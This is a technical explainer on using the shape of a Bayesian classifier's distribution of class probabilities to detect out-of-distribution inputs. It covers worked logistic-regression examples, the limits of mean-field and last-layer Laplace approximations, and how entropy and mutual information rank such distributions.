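# Using the shape of a Bayesian model's predictive distribution to detect out-of-distribution inputs

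## What a Bayesian classifier predicts, and the shapes its predictions take

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers produce a probability for each class, not just a label. For example, a program that classifies tumours as benign or malignant might give a scan a probability of 0.8 of being malignant. The program learns to produce these probabilities from training data, a collection of inputs with known labels. Learning means adjusting the program's parameters, which in a neural network are the weights of its connections and often number in the millions.

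Ordinary training settles on one setting of a classifier's parameters. A Bayesian classifier instead weights every possible setting by how plausible the training data make it. Each setting gives its own class probabilities for an input, and these may lie close together or far apart across settings. Researchers have tried to use that pattern to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Because "bird" is not among its possible answers, the network divides its probability between cat and dog, and may put nearly all of it on one of them.

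### Prior, posterior and averaged prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the parameters w that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. The training data D then raise or lower the weight of each setting according to how well it predicts the observed labels. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

This new distribution is the posterior. A parameter draw is one setting of the parameters w, taken at random from the posterior. Each draw gives a complete classifier, with its own probability p(y | x, w) that the input x has the label y.

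To get one prediction out of all these classifiers, the Bayesian method averages them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The averaged prediction is a weighted average in which each setting counts in proportion to its posterior probability (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). This average is an integral over all settings, which nobody can compute exactly for a modern neural network, so practitioners draw several settings from the posterior and take the plain average of their predictions. If five draws give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for the tumour scan, the averaged prediction is 0.8.

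Statisticians call the averaged prediction the posterior predictive distribution. It is a distribution over labels, so with two classes it consists of one number and its complement, here 0.8 and 0.2, and has no peaks or width. The distribution of class probabilities does have a shape. It is the spread of values that different parameter draws give to one class for one input, and a histogram of the five numbers above would be a rough picture of it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call it a second-order distribution because it is a distribution over probabilities. Many papers loosely call it the posterior predictive distribution as well, so the name can be confusing.

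### Four shapes

Take an input with two possible classes, 0 and 1, and plot the probability of class 1 under each parameter draw.

A single peak close to 0 or 1 means nearly all plausible models put a high probability on the same class. This usually counts as a confident prediction.

A narrow peak near 0.5 means that plausible models all predict roughly even odds for the two classes. Researchers take this as a sign of class overlap, where the same input can belong to either class, so no amount of data would make its label certain. For example, two patients may have identical test results although only one has the disease.

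A flat spread from 0 to 1 means that every probability is about as plausible as every other. It usually stands for ignorance.

Two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, mean that each plausible model makes a confident prediction but that the predictions conflict. Sparse data can produce this shape because the boundary between the classes could plausibly lie on either side of the input.

The narrow peak, the flat spread and the pair of peaks can all give the same averaged prediction, exactly 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin, whose averaged probability of heads is 1/2 both when every bias is equally plausible and when the coin is known to be fair. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis with a group who make firm diagnoses that contradict each other. A patient would want to know which group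 had examined them, but couldn't tell from the average opinion.

The simplest example is a classifier whose inputs all look alike, so that its only parameter is p, the probability of class 1. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), covers the numbers from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b). The prior here is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Each observed case of class 1 multiplies the density by p, which adds 1 to a, and each case of class 0 multiplies it by 1−p, which adds 1 to b. After 50 cases of each class, the posterior is Beta(51, 51). The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has fallen from 0.289 to 0.049, and about 95% of the probability now lies between 0.40 and 0.60. In general, after n cases of each class the mean stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1/(2√(2n+3)), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

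Adding counts to a flat prior cannot produce two peaks. A Beta curve has two peaks only when a and b are both below 1, but a flat prior starts both at 1 and new cases can only raise them. Two peaks therefore require either a prior that already has them or a model in which the class probability depends less directly on the parameters. The table uses Beta(0.1, 0.1) only as an example of a two-peaked shape. The table's last column gives the averaged prediction after one more case of class 1.

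| Shape | Example | Average | Standard deviation | Average after one more case of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak near 1 | Beta(51, 1) | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.981 |
| Narrow peak at 0.5 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.505 |
| Flat spread | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.667 |
| Two peaks | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.917 |

A single new label therefore affects three classifiers very differently, even though their averaged predictions are the same. The narrow peak hardly moves, while the two peaks nearly collapse into one.

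Researchers disagree about whether to interpret a two-peaked distribution differently from a flat one. Wimmer and colleagues consider the extreme case, with half the probability exactly at 0 and half exactly at 1. They argue that this distribution represents substantial knowledge, because the true probability must be one of two values and a single label would show which, whereas a flat distribution rules nothing out. They add that the flat distribution is ambiguous, since it would also describe someone who knew that all probabilities were equally common. Heiss and colleagues accept the theoretical difference between the two shapes but advise treating both, in practice, as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

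The practical advice seems better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, if only because a few draws cannot show the shape of a distribution. Deep ensembles, a common way of getting draws from neural networks, usually have five to ten members, according to Wimmer and colleagues. If half of all plausible models are certain of class 0 and half are certain of class 1, five independent draws will all agree one time in sixteen, and the prediction will look confident.

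With three classes, each draw is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one class. The draws cluster in the centre when the classes overlap, and in different corners when the draws contradict each other. Researchers disagree about what an unfamiliar input should produce. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) describes one proposal that spreads the distribution over the whole triangle and another that concentrates it on the edges.

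*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) sorts predictions only by how close the average lies to a corner and how tightly the draws cluster around it. This scheme puts the flat spread and the two peaks in the same category. It also covers a case that the four shapes leave out, an average near a corner with scattered draws. For example, if nine draws give a class a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.05, the average is still about 0.90, and only the spread shows that one draw is far from the rest.

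### Two kinds of uncertainty

The shapes distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the true class probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely in each case, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas they can't know the result of the toss in advance. The position of each draw between 0 and 1 expresses aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among draws expresses epistemic uncertainty.

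The distinction is not useful when a system must choose a label at once, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this point to defend relying on the average. It becomes useful when the system can decline to answer, pass the case to a person or request more labelled data. More data of the same kind will narrow a flat spread but will not remove class overlap.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the classifier receives. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding location as a feature explains much of the difference.

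Epistemic uncertainty depends on which models are considered. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, every straight line that correctly separates a small training set classifies a new point as positive. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some that fit the same data classify the point as negative. A posterior covers only the settings of the chosen model, so its draws may all agree because the choice of model is narrow as much as because data is plentiful.

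### From disagreement to detection

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) describes the behaviour that OOD detection relies on. The draws should agree on inputs like the training data, even where classes overlap and the agreed probability is near 0.5. They should disagree more as inputs move away from the training data. The paper presents this as an aim that depends on a suitable choice of prior. Bayes' rule does not guarantee it, and whether real classifiers behave this way is an empirical question.

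Without a measure of disagreement, uncertainty from overlapping classes can look the same as uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) shows this in a synthetic experiment with three classes defined by a known formula, so the true overlap can be computed at every point. On a scale from 0 (one class certain) to 1 (all equally likely), the overlap was 0.994 at the centre of the three classes and 0 at a point far from the data. Entropy, a common score for how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, reached its maximum at both points, even though the true label at the distant point was certain and the uncertainty there came only from the model's lack of knowledge.

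A detector gives each input a score, which should be higher for OOD inputs, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

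Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Using entropy as the score gave an AUROC of 0.97, though some clothing still scored very low and some badly formed digits very high. The AUROC also depends on the choice of OOD data. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far OOD inputs, which differ greatly from the training data and are easy to detect, from near ones, which a detector can easily confuse with ordinary inputs. An AUROC for clothing against digits is little guide to how well the same detector would do with an unfamiliar style of handwriting.

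### How to obtain the draws

Several methods produce parameter draws, and they need very different amounts of computation. Markov chain sampling takes a random walk through the possible parameter settings, accepting or rejecting each step by a rule that makes it visit settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a version that uses the slope of the posterior to take long steps that are seldom rejected. Given enough time, both sample the true posterior.

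The remaining methods replace the posterior with something easier to handle. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameter setting and fits a bell curve to the posterior around it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) applies this method to logistic regression. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member that most closely resembles the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network, then repeats the prediction many times with random units switched off and treats the results as draws from an approximate posterior. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and uses their predictions as the draws.

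The choice of method affects the shape. Gillis and colleagues point out that dropout and deep ensembles sample from their own distributions rather than the true posterior. Valdenegro-Toro compared several methods on training sets of increasing size, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty clearly fell for ensembles, and for Monte Carlo dropout in a classification task, but dropout's uncertainty stayed about the same in a regression task, where the output is a number rather than a class. Even within one method, the spread varies with the details of training. According to Heiss and colleagues, disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble changes with the learning rate, batch size and strength of regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler models), and practitioners usually choose these settings without considering disagreement.

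## A logistic regression in which missing data produce two peaks

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can produce two peaks, which starting from a flat prior and counting cases never does. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the logit z into a probability p. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 5 gives 0.993 and a logit of −5 gives 0.007.

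Suppose a logistic regression classifies tumours as benign (class 0) or malignant (class 1) from their size and density. Both features are differences from the training average, so an average tumour has size 0 and density 0. The training tumours vary widely in size, but nearly all have densities between −1 and 1.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain probabilities

The posterior over the weights w of a logistic regression is roughly Gaussian, and the Laplace approximation supplies a Gaussian for it, N(m, S). Here m holds the mean of each weight. The covariance matrix S holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. The logit at input x is the weighted sum w·x, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian too:

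z ~ N(m·x, xᵀSx)

The mean m·x is the logit computed with the average weights. The variance xᵀSx is large when x has large values in features whose weights are uncertain.

In the tumour example, let the weights on size and density be uncorrelated, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for size, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for density. The density weight is less certain because the training scans hardly differ in density. For two tumours of average size, one with density 0.5 and the other with density 5, the logit has mean 0, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second.

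A draw with a density weight of 1 gives the first tumour a probability of 0.62 and the second 0.993, while a draw with a weight of −1 gives them 0.38 and 0.007. Each draw tilts the boundary between benign and malignant by a different amount. The tilt hardly matters among the training scans, but at density 5 it moves the boundary by several units of size, which puts the second tumour clearly on one side or the other.

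### When one peak becomes two

The probability p = σ(z) has a logit-normal distribution, meaning that its logit z is Gaussian. Its density at p is the Gaussian density at z divided by p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid. This division raises the density near 0 and 1, where the sigmoid maps wide ranges of logits to narrow ranges of probabilities. Logits between 3 and 5, for example, become probabilities between 0.953 and 0.993.

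For a logit with mean 0 and variance s², the logarithm of the density of p is, up to a constant,

−z²/(2s²) − log(p(1 − p))

The first term favours logits near 0 and the second favours probabilities near 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to z is −z/s² + (2p − 1), and 2p − 1 equals tanh(z/2), so every peak or trough satisfies

z = s² tanh(z/2)

One solution is always z = 0, where p = 0.5. There, the left side has slope 1 and the right side has slope s²/2. If s² is at most 2, the tanh curve starts no steeper than the straight line and never meets it again, because it bends downwards to the right of zero. The only peak is then at p = 0.5. If s² is greater than 2, the curve starts above the line and crosses it later, and by symmetry it also crosses the line on the left. These two crossings are peaks, with a trough between them at p = 0.5.

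| Standard deviation of the logit | Variance | Peaks of p | Share of draws outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 27% |
| 5 | 25 | practically 0 and 1 | 66% |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both tumours, but the predictive distribution has one narrow peak for the tumour with density 0.5 and two peaks for the tumour with density 5. As the variance grows, the distribution changes gradually from a narrow peak to a nearly flat spread and then to two peaks. At the threshold between one peak and two, the probability density stays between 0.94 and 1.13 from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9, while a perfectly flat distribution would have a density of 1. This gradual change is another reason not to treat the flat and two-peaked shapes as very different signals.

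More data narrow the posterior, and when the prior is weak the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of scans. With about 13 times as many scans of the same kind, the variance at density 5 drops from 25 to just below 2 and the two peaks merge. With 100 times as many, the standard deviation there is 0.5, and the distribution looks just like the ordinary tumour's did with the original data. The draws can agree at density 5 even if none of the new scans has a density near 5, but only because the model assumes that the logit changes linearly with density.

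### Far from the data

To see what happens at great distances, move the input away from the average scan in a fixed direction u, so that x = au, and let the distance a grow. The logit is then a times w·u. If a draw has w·u above zero, its logit grows without limit and its probability approaches 1. If w·u is below zero, the probability approaches 0. The distribution therefore becomes two spikes, and the weight of the spike at 1 is the share of draws with w·u above zero:

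Φ(r), where r = u·m / √(uᵀSu)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. r is the mean slope of the logit in direction u divided by the slope's standard deviation, so it measures how strongly the training data determine the slope's sign. r does not depend on a, because the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to distance.

| r | Draws that favour the less likely class | Chance that five draws all agree |
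|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 42% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 99.3% |

In the tumour example, r is 0 in the density direction, so the draws split evenly and their disagreement is a clear warning. In the size direction, r is 1.5/0.5 = 3. A tumour of size 1 gets an averaged prediction of about 0.81. For a tumour of size 1,000, which no patient could have, the averaged prediction is 0.9987, and nearly every draw predicts a probability close to 1. A detector based on disagreement or on predictions near 0.5 would therefore rate the impossible tumour as more familiar than an ordinary one.

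Counting peaks would not help. At size 10, the logit has mean 15 and standard deviation 5, and the density of p still has a second peak close to 0. However, only 0.13% of the draws fall below 0.5, so even a sample of 100 draws has about a 13% chance of including one.

Logistic regression on the raw features also cannot be more uncertain in a gap between two groups of training inputs than at the group where it is more uncertain. The variance xᵀSx is a convex function of x, so on a line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the values at the ends. A neural network can avoid this restriction because its last layer is usually a regression on features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute, and the variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) may rise and fall as x moves across a gap. Whether it does depends on how the posterior is approximated.

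### What independent weights lose

Variational inference on neural networks often uses the mean-field approximation, which gives every weight its own Gaussian and ignores correlations between weights. Foong, Li and colleagues tested it on regression in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), training small networks on two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones in the gap between them, but the mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the clusters.

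Correlations between weights matter because many different curves pass through both clusters, and moving from one curve to another requires changing several weights together. Changing one weight alone makes the curve miss the data. An approximation with independent weights can't represent these joint changes, so it must either fit the data badly or keep the weights' variances small.

Foong and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an incoming signal a. If only the output weights are uncertain, and they are independent, the variance of the output is

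Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

where b is a constant term. Every term in the sum is convex in x, so the total is convex and cannot bulge in the middle. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which can lower the variance at the clusters while leaving it high between them. When the researchers kept the same kind of fixed features but used a full covariance matrix for the output weights, the uncertainty in the gap appeared.

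They then took nine standard regression datasets and, for each feature in turn, held out the middle third of the data along that feature as the test set (a "gap split"). On seven datasets, mean-field inference did about as well as linearised Laplace, which treats the network as linear around its trained weights. It failed badly on the other two. On a naval propulsion dataset, using a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, its average test log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from 5.8 on an ordinary split to −385 on the gap split. Ordinary training with no posterior scored −260 on the gap split, and linearised Laplace scored −16.

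*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) made this limitation more precise and allowed the first layer to be uncertain as well. It proves that with one hidden layer, on certain lines between two points, the mean-field variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two points. If a classifier's logits have a standard deviation of 0.5 at both points, their variance in between is at most 0.5. As long as the logit is roughly Gaussian with mean 0, this is well below the threshold of 2 for two peaks, so the gap would look like class overlap. The paper also proves a stricter limit for Monte Carlo dropout, whose variance is convex everywhere if dropout isn't applied to the inputs.

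With two hidden layers, both methods can in principle represent any continuous mean and variance, so these limits disappear. In the paper's experiments, however, training did not find such solutions. Both methods often underestimated the standard deviation between clusters by a factor of ten, and adding more layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a solution with the right uncertainty between clusters, training removed that uncertainty, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

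Other papers reach milder conclusions. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a three-layer mean-field network showed considerable uncertainty in a gap in the data, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) questions whether the mean-field approximation is generally too restrictive, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was better only in accuracy in its single-layer comparison. The failure is therefore not universal and clearly depends on depth and the choice of test.

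Mean-field inference can also overestimate predictive uncertainty. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is Gaussian and the mean-field variance of each weight is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of S⁻¹. They proved that when every weight has the same prior variance, mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain at the training inputs and must therefore be too certain in some other directions.

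To see how this formula affects the two peaks, suppose that two features always have equal values in the training data. The data then constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Let the posterior variance be 0.02 in the direction (1, 1)/√2, where the data lie, and 1 in the direction (1, −1)/√2, where there are none. Both diagonal entries of S⁻¹ are (50 + 1)/2 = 25.5, so mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 1/25.5 ≈ 0.039, and the variance is the same in every direction.

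| Direction of the input | Exact variance at distance 5 | Mean-field variance at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data lie | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Where there are no data | 25 | 0.98 |

If the mean logit in the unseen direction is 0, the exact posterior gives two peaks, with 66% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. The mean-field approximation gives a single peak at 0.5, with under 3% of draws in those ranges. It also gives inputs at the same distance the same variance in both directions, so the variance no longer helps distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

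With many weights, the mean-field approximation can instead overestimate the variance. Odgers and colleagues show that if all training inputs lie on one diagonal line, the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance as the number of weights grows, even on that line. With 1,024 weights, the prediction at a familiar input was almost the same as before training. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) describes a similar return to the prior in some very wide networks. Such a model would flag every input as out-of-distribution. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes building each weight matrix from two smaller random matrices. Weights with a common factor then vary together, which restores some of the correlations between weights with little computation.

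### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

An approach that needs less computation leaves the trained network unchanged and applies the Laplace approximation only to its last layer. For two classes, this is Bayesian logistic regression on the network's features. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses how such a classifier behaves far from the data. Without a posterior, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

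A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the features grow along a fixed direction v in proportion to the input's distance from the origin. The last layer therefore behaves like the tumour classifier, with r = v·m/√(vᵀSv).

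Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the averaged prediction by σ(m·φ/√(1 + (π/8)φᵀSφ)), where φ stands for the features. Far away this tends to σ(1.6r), which is close to Φ(r). They prove that the confidence in the limit is at most

σ(‖m‖ / √((π/8)λ))

where ‖m‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest posterior variance in any direction. This bound is always below 1, but it can be very close to 1. For the tumour classifier it is 0.992, and by this approximation the classifier reaches it in the direction of size. The theorem therefore rules out complete certainty but doesn't promise a useful warning.

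The experiments used pairs of easily confused classes from four image datasets, with random noise multiplied by 100 as the OOD inputs. The ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on this noise, and their AUROC ranged from 0.002 to 0.505. With a Bayesian last layer, the average confidence fell to between 51% and 68% and the AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 1.00. However, the researchers had chosen the prior variance partly to make predictions on random noise uncertain. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the handwritten digits. The predicted classes should stay the same, because the approximation doesn't move the decision boundary.

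The theorem covers only two classes, and the results for more classes were mixed. With noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer reached an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On all ten MNIST digits, its average confidence on the noise was 99.9% and its AUROC was 0.096, which means it was usually more confident on noise than on digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the same task.

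*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) identifies two limitations of the last-layer method. It assumes a posterior with a single peak, and it ignores uncertainty about the features. The second seems more serious for detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the tumour example shows, weights with a single-peaked posterior can give class probabilities with two peaks. But if the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar input into the same features as a familiar one, the model will give both inputs the same predictive distribution, whatever the posterior over the last layer.

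Training does little to make the earlier layers keep such inputs apart. In *BaCOUn*, Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify synthetic data and found that its features, though good for classification, were useless for predicting which inputs were OOD. A Bayesian last layer on such features remained confident far from the data, because none of its plausible boundaries enclosed the training data. They therefore generated artificial points around the edge of the data and trained the network to recognise them as an extra class before fitting the Bayesian last layer. On synthetic data, uncertainty then rose away from the training inputs.

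Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) propose another remedy in a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) to the logits. It contributes almost nothing near the data, but its variance grows with the cube of distance instead of the square. The mean logit still grows only in proportion to distance, so r shrinks towards 0 and the two spikes become equal. With C classes, the averaged prediction provably approaches 1/C for each class.

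This guarantee applies to the far limit, but realistic OOD inputs are often much closer. The follow-up paper measured each detector's false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets. When the researchers tuned the extension without OOD examples, the rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for networks trained on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2%, but made confidence slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

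## Six example distributions and the measures that rank them

A detector needs a measure that turns each distribution of class probabilities into a single number, which it can compare with a threshold. Different measures can rank the same distributions differently. The most common measures are based on Shannon entropy.

### Entropy and mutual information

For two classes, a prediction p has the entropy

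H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. With K classes, the sum has one term per class and the maximum is log₂ K, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes.

Take an ensemble whose M members predict p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄. Three quantities describe it:

- Total entropy: H(p̄)
- Expected entropy: (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

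Researchers usually treat them as measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

If four members all predict 0.5, the total entropy and each member's entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If the members instead predict 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

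Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the members and their average. For two classes,

KL(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is zero when a and b are equal and grows without limit as b approaches 0 or 1 while a stays fixed at any other value. Mutual information can also be interpreted as how much we would learn, on average, from a single label about which member is right. We would learn nothing if all members predict 0.5, but if half predict 0.01 and half predict 0.99, one label would almost determine which half is right.

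### Six distributions

Wimmer and colleagues questioned whether these quantities measure what researchers think they measure. They compared six distributions for the probability of class 1. The table gives the scores in bits.

| Distribution | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, variance 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
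| Beta(8, 2) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Flat from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Flat from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Equal spikes at 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The flat distribution from 0 to 1 usually represents complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Its expected entropy is 0.72 bits, which suggests considerable class overlap, but a learner that knows nothing has no basis for estimating overlap. Mutual information is highest for the distribution with two spikes, which Wimmer and colleagues regard as a sign of substantial knowledge.

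They judge the measures against six requirements, or axioms. No score should be negative. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero when the whole distribution sits at a single point. Epistemic and total uncertainty should be highest for the flat distribution. Spreading a distribution out without changing its average should not lower epistemic or total uncertainty and, in a stricter version of this requirement, should raise both. Moving a distribution towards even odds should not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. Moving a distribution without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

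The entropy measures break several of these rules. Mutual information is not highest for the flat distribution. Total entropy depends only on the average, so it stays the same when a distribution spreads out around that average. Mutual information also changes when a distribution moves. The two narrower flat distributions both have a width of 0.4, but the one closer to the edge scores slightly higher. Wimmer and colleagues overstate the difference by giving the scores as 0.04 and 0.08; the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports values that match the formula, 0.027 and 0.030 in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

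Wimmer and colleagues were wrong in one of their criticisms, that spreading a distribution out around the same average can lower its mutual information. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that it never does. The original counterexample compared equal spikes at 0.45 and 0.95 with the flat distribution, but their averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so the axiom does not cover this case. Mutual information in fact rises from 0.24 bits for the spikes to 0.28 bits for the flat distribution.

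The strict version of the spreading axiom also conflicts with the axiom that the flat distribution has the most epistemic uncertainty. If each probability p in the flat distribution moves to 1 with chance p and to 0 with chance 1 − p, the result is two equal spikes. The average movement from every p is zero, so the overall average stays at 0.5, and under the strict axiom the spikes must have more epistemic uncertainty than the flat distribution. Under the weaker version of the spreading axiom, the two can only tie.

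Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among predictions better than it measures ignorance. That is a serious objection if the goal is to measure how much a learner knows. It matters less for detection, where two conflicting peaks are the pattern to be detected. Mutual information also increases steadily as the distribution approaches that pattern. In the tumour classifier, it is 0.04 bits for the average-sized tumour with density 0.5, 0.22 bits where one peak turns into two, and 0.65 bits at density 5. A threshold on mutual information could therefore flag the last tumour, with no need to count peaks.

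### Splitting uncertainty into parts

Another objection is that total entropy always equals expected entropy plus mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues argue that before a learner has seen any data, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, their difference is then zero, which implies no aleatoric uncertainty even when the classes overlap. They conclude that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Expected entropy does not provide even that bound, because it averages over models that may all be wrong.

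They looked for this problem in real classifiers by training deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, with ten parameter draws each, on between 1% and 100% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. True class overlap does not depend on the number of training images, so they expected aleatoric estimates to rise towards a constant value. The estimates instead started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset.

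| Deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training images | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of what looked like class overlap with 1% of the data disappeared with more data, so it was epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information even rose when the amount of data doubled from 1% to 2%. With very little data, the networks seem to have made similarly vague predictions, and they needed more data to make confident predictions that disagreed. A detector based on mutual information could therefore miss the epistemic uncertainty of a badly undertrained ensemble.

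The choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. With 1% of the MNIST images, mutual information was 0.77 for the Laplace approximation and 0.02 for the deep ensemble, so a threshold chosen for one method would not work for the other.

In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of the images. At 10% resolution, an MNIST digit has only three by three pixels. The deep ensemble's expected entropy rose from 0.005 to 0.53, while its mutual information rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. They had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat and count this behaviour as inconsistent. The behaviour could also be correct, since tens of thousands of tiny images may be enough to show reliably that the digits overlap.

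They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes increasingly close to squares. The deep ensemble responded roughly as expected, mainly with higher expected entropy, but most of the Laplace approximation's uncertainty was mutual information. It is hard to say which was right, because a square is ambiguous between tall and wide but also unlike the training rectangles, which were all clearly one or the other. Both methods also became more uncertain on polygons with three to five corners, which belonged to neither class. For the Laplace approximation, the increase was almost entirely in mutual information, while for the deep ensemble both expected entropy and mutual information rose.

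### Why the entropy of the distribution itself fails
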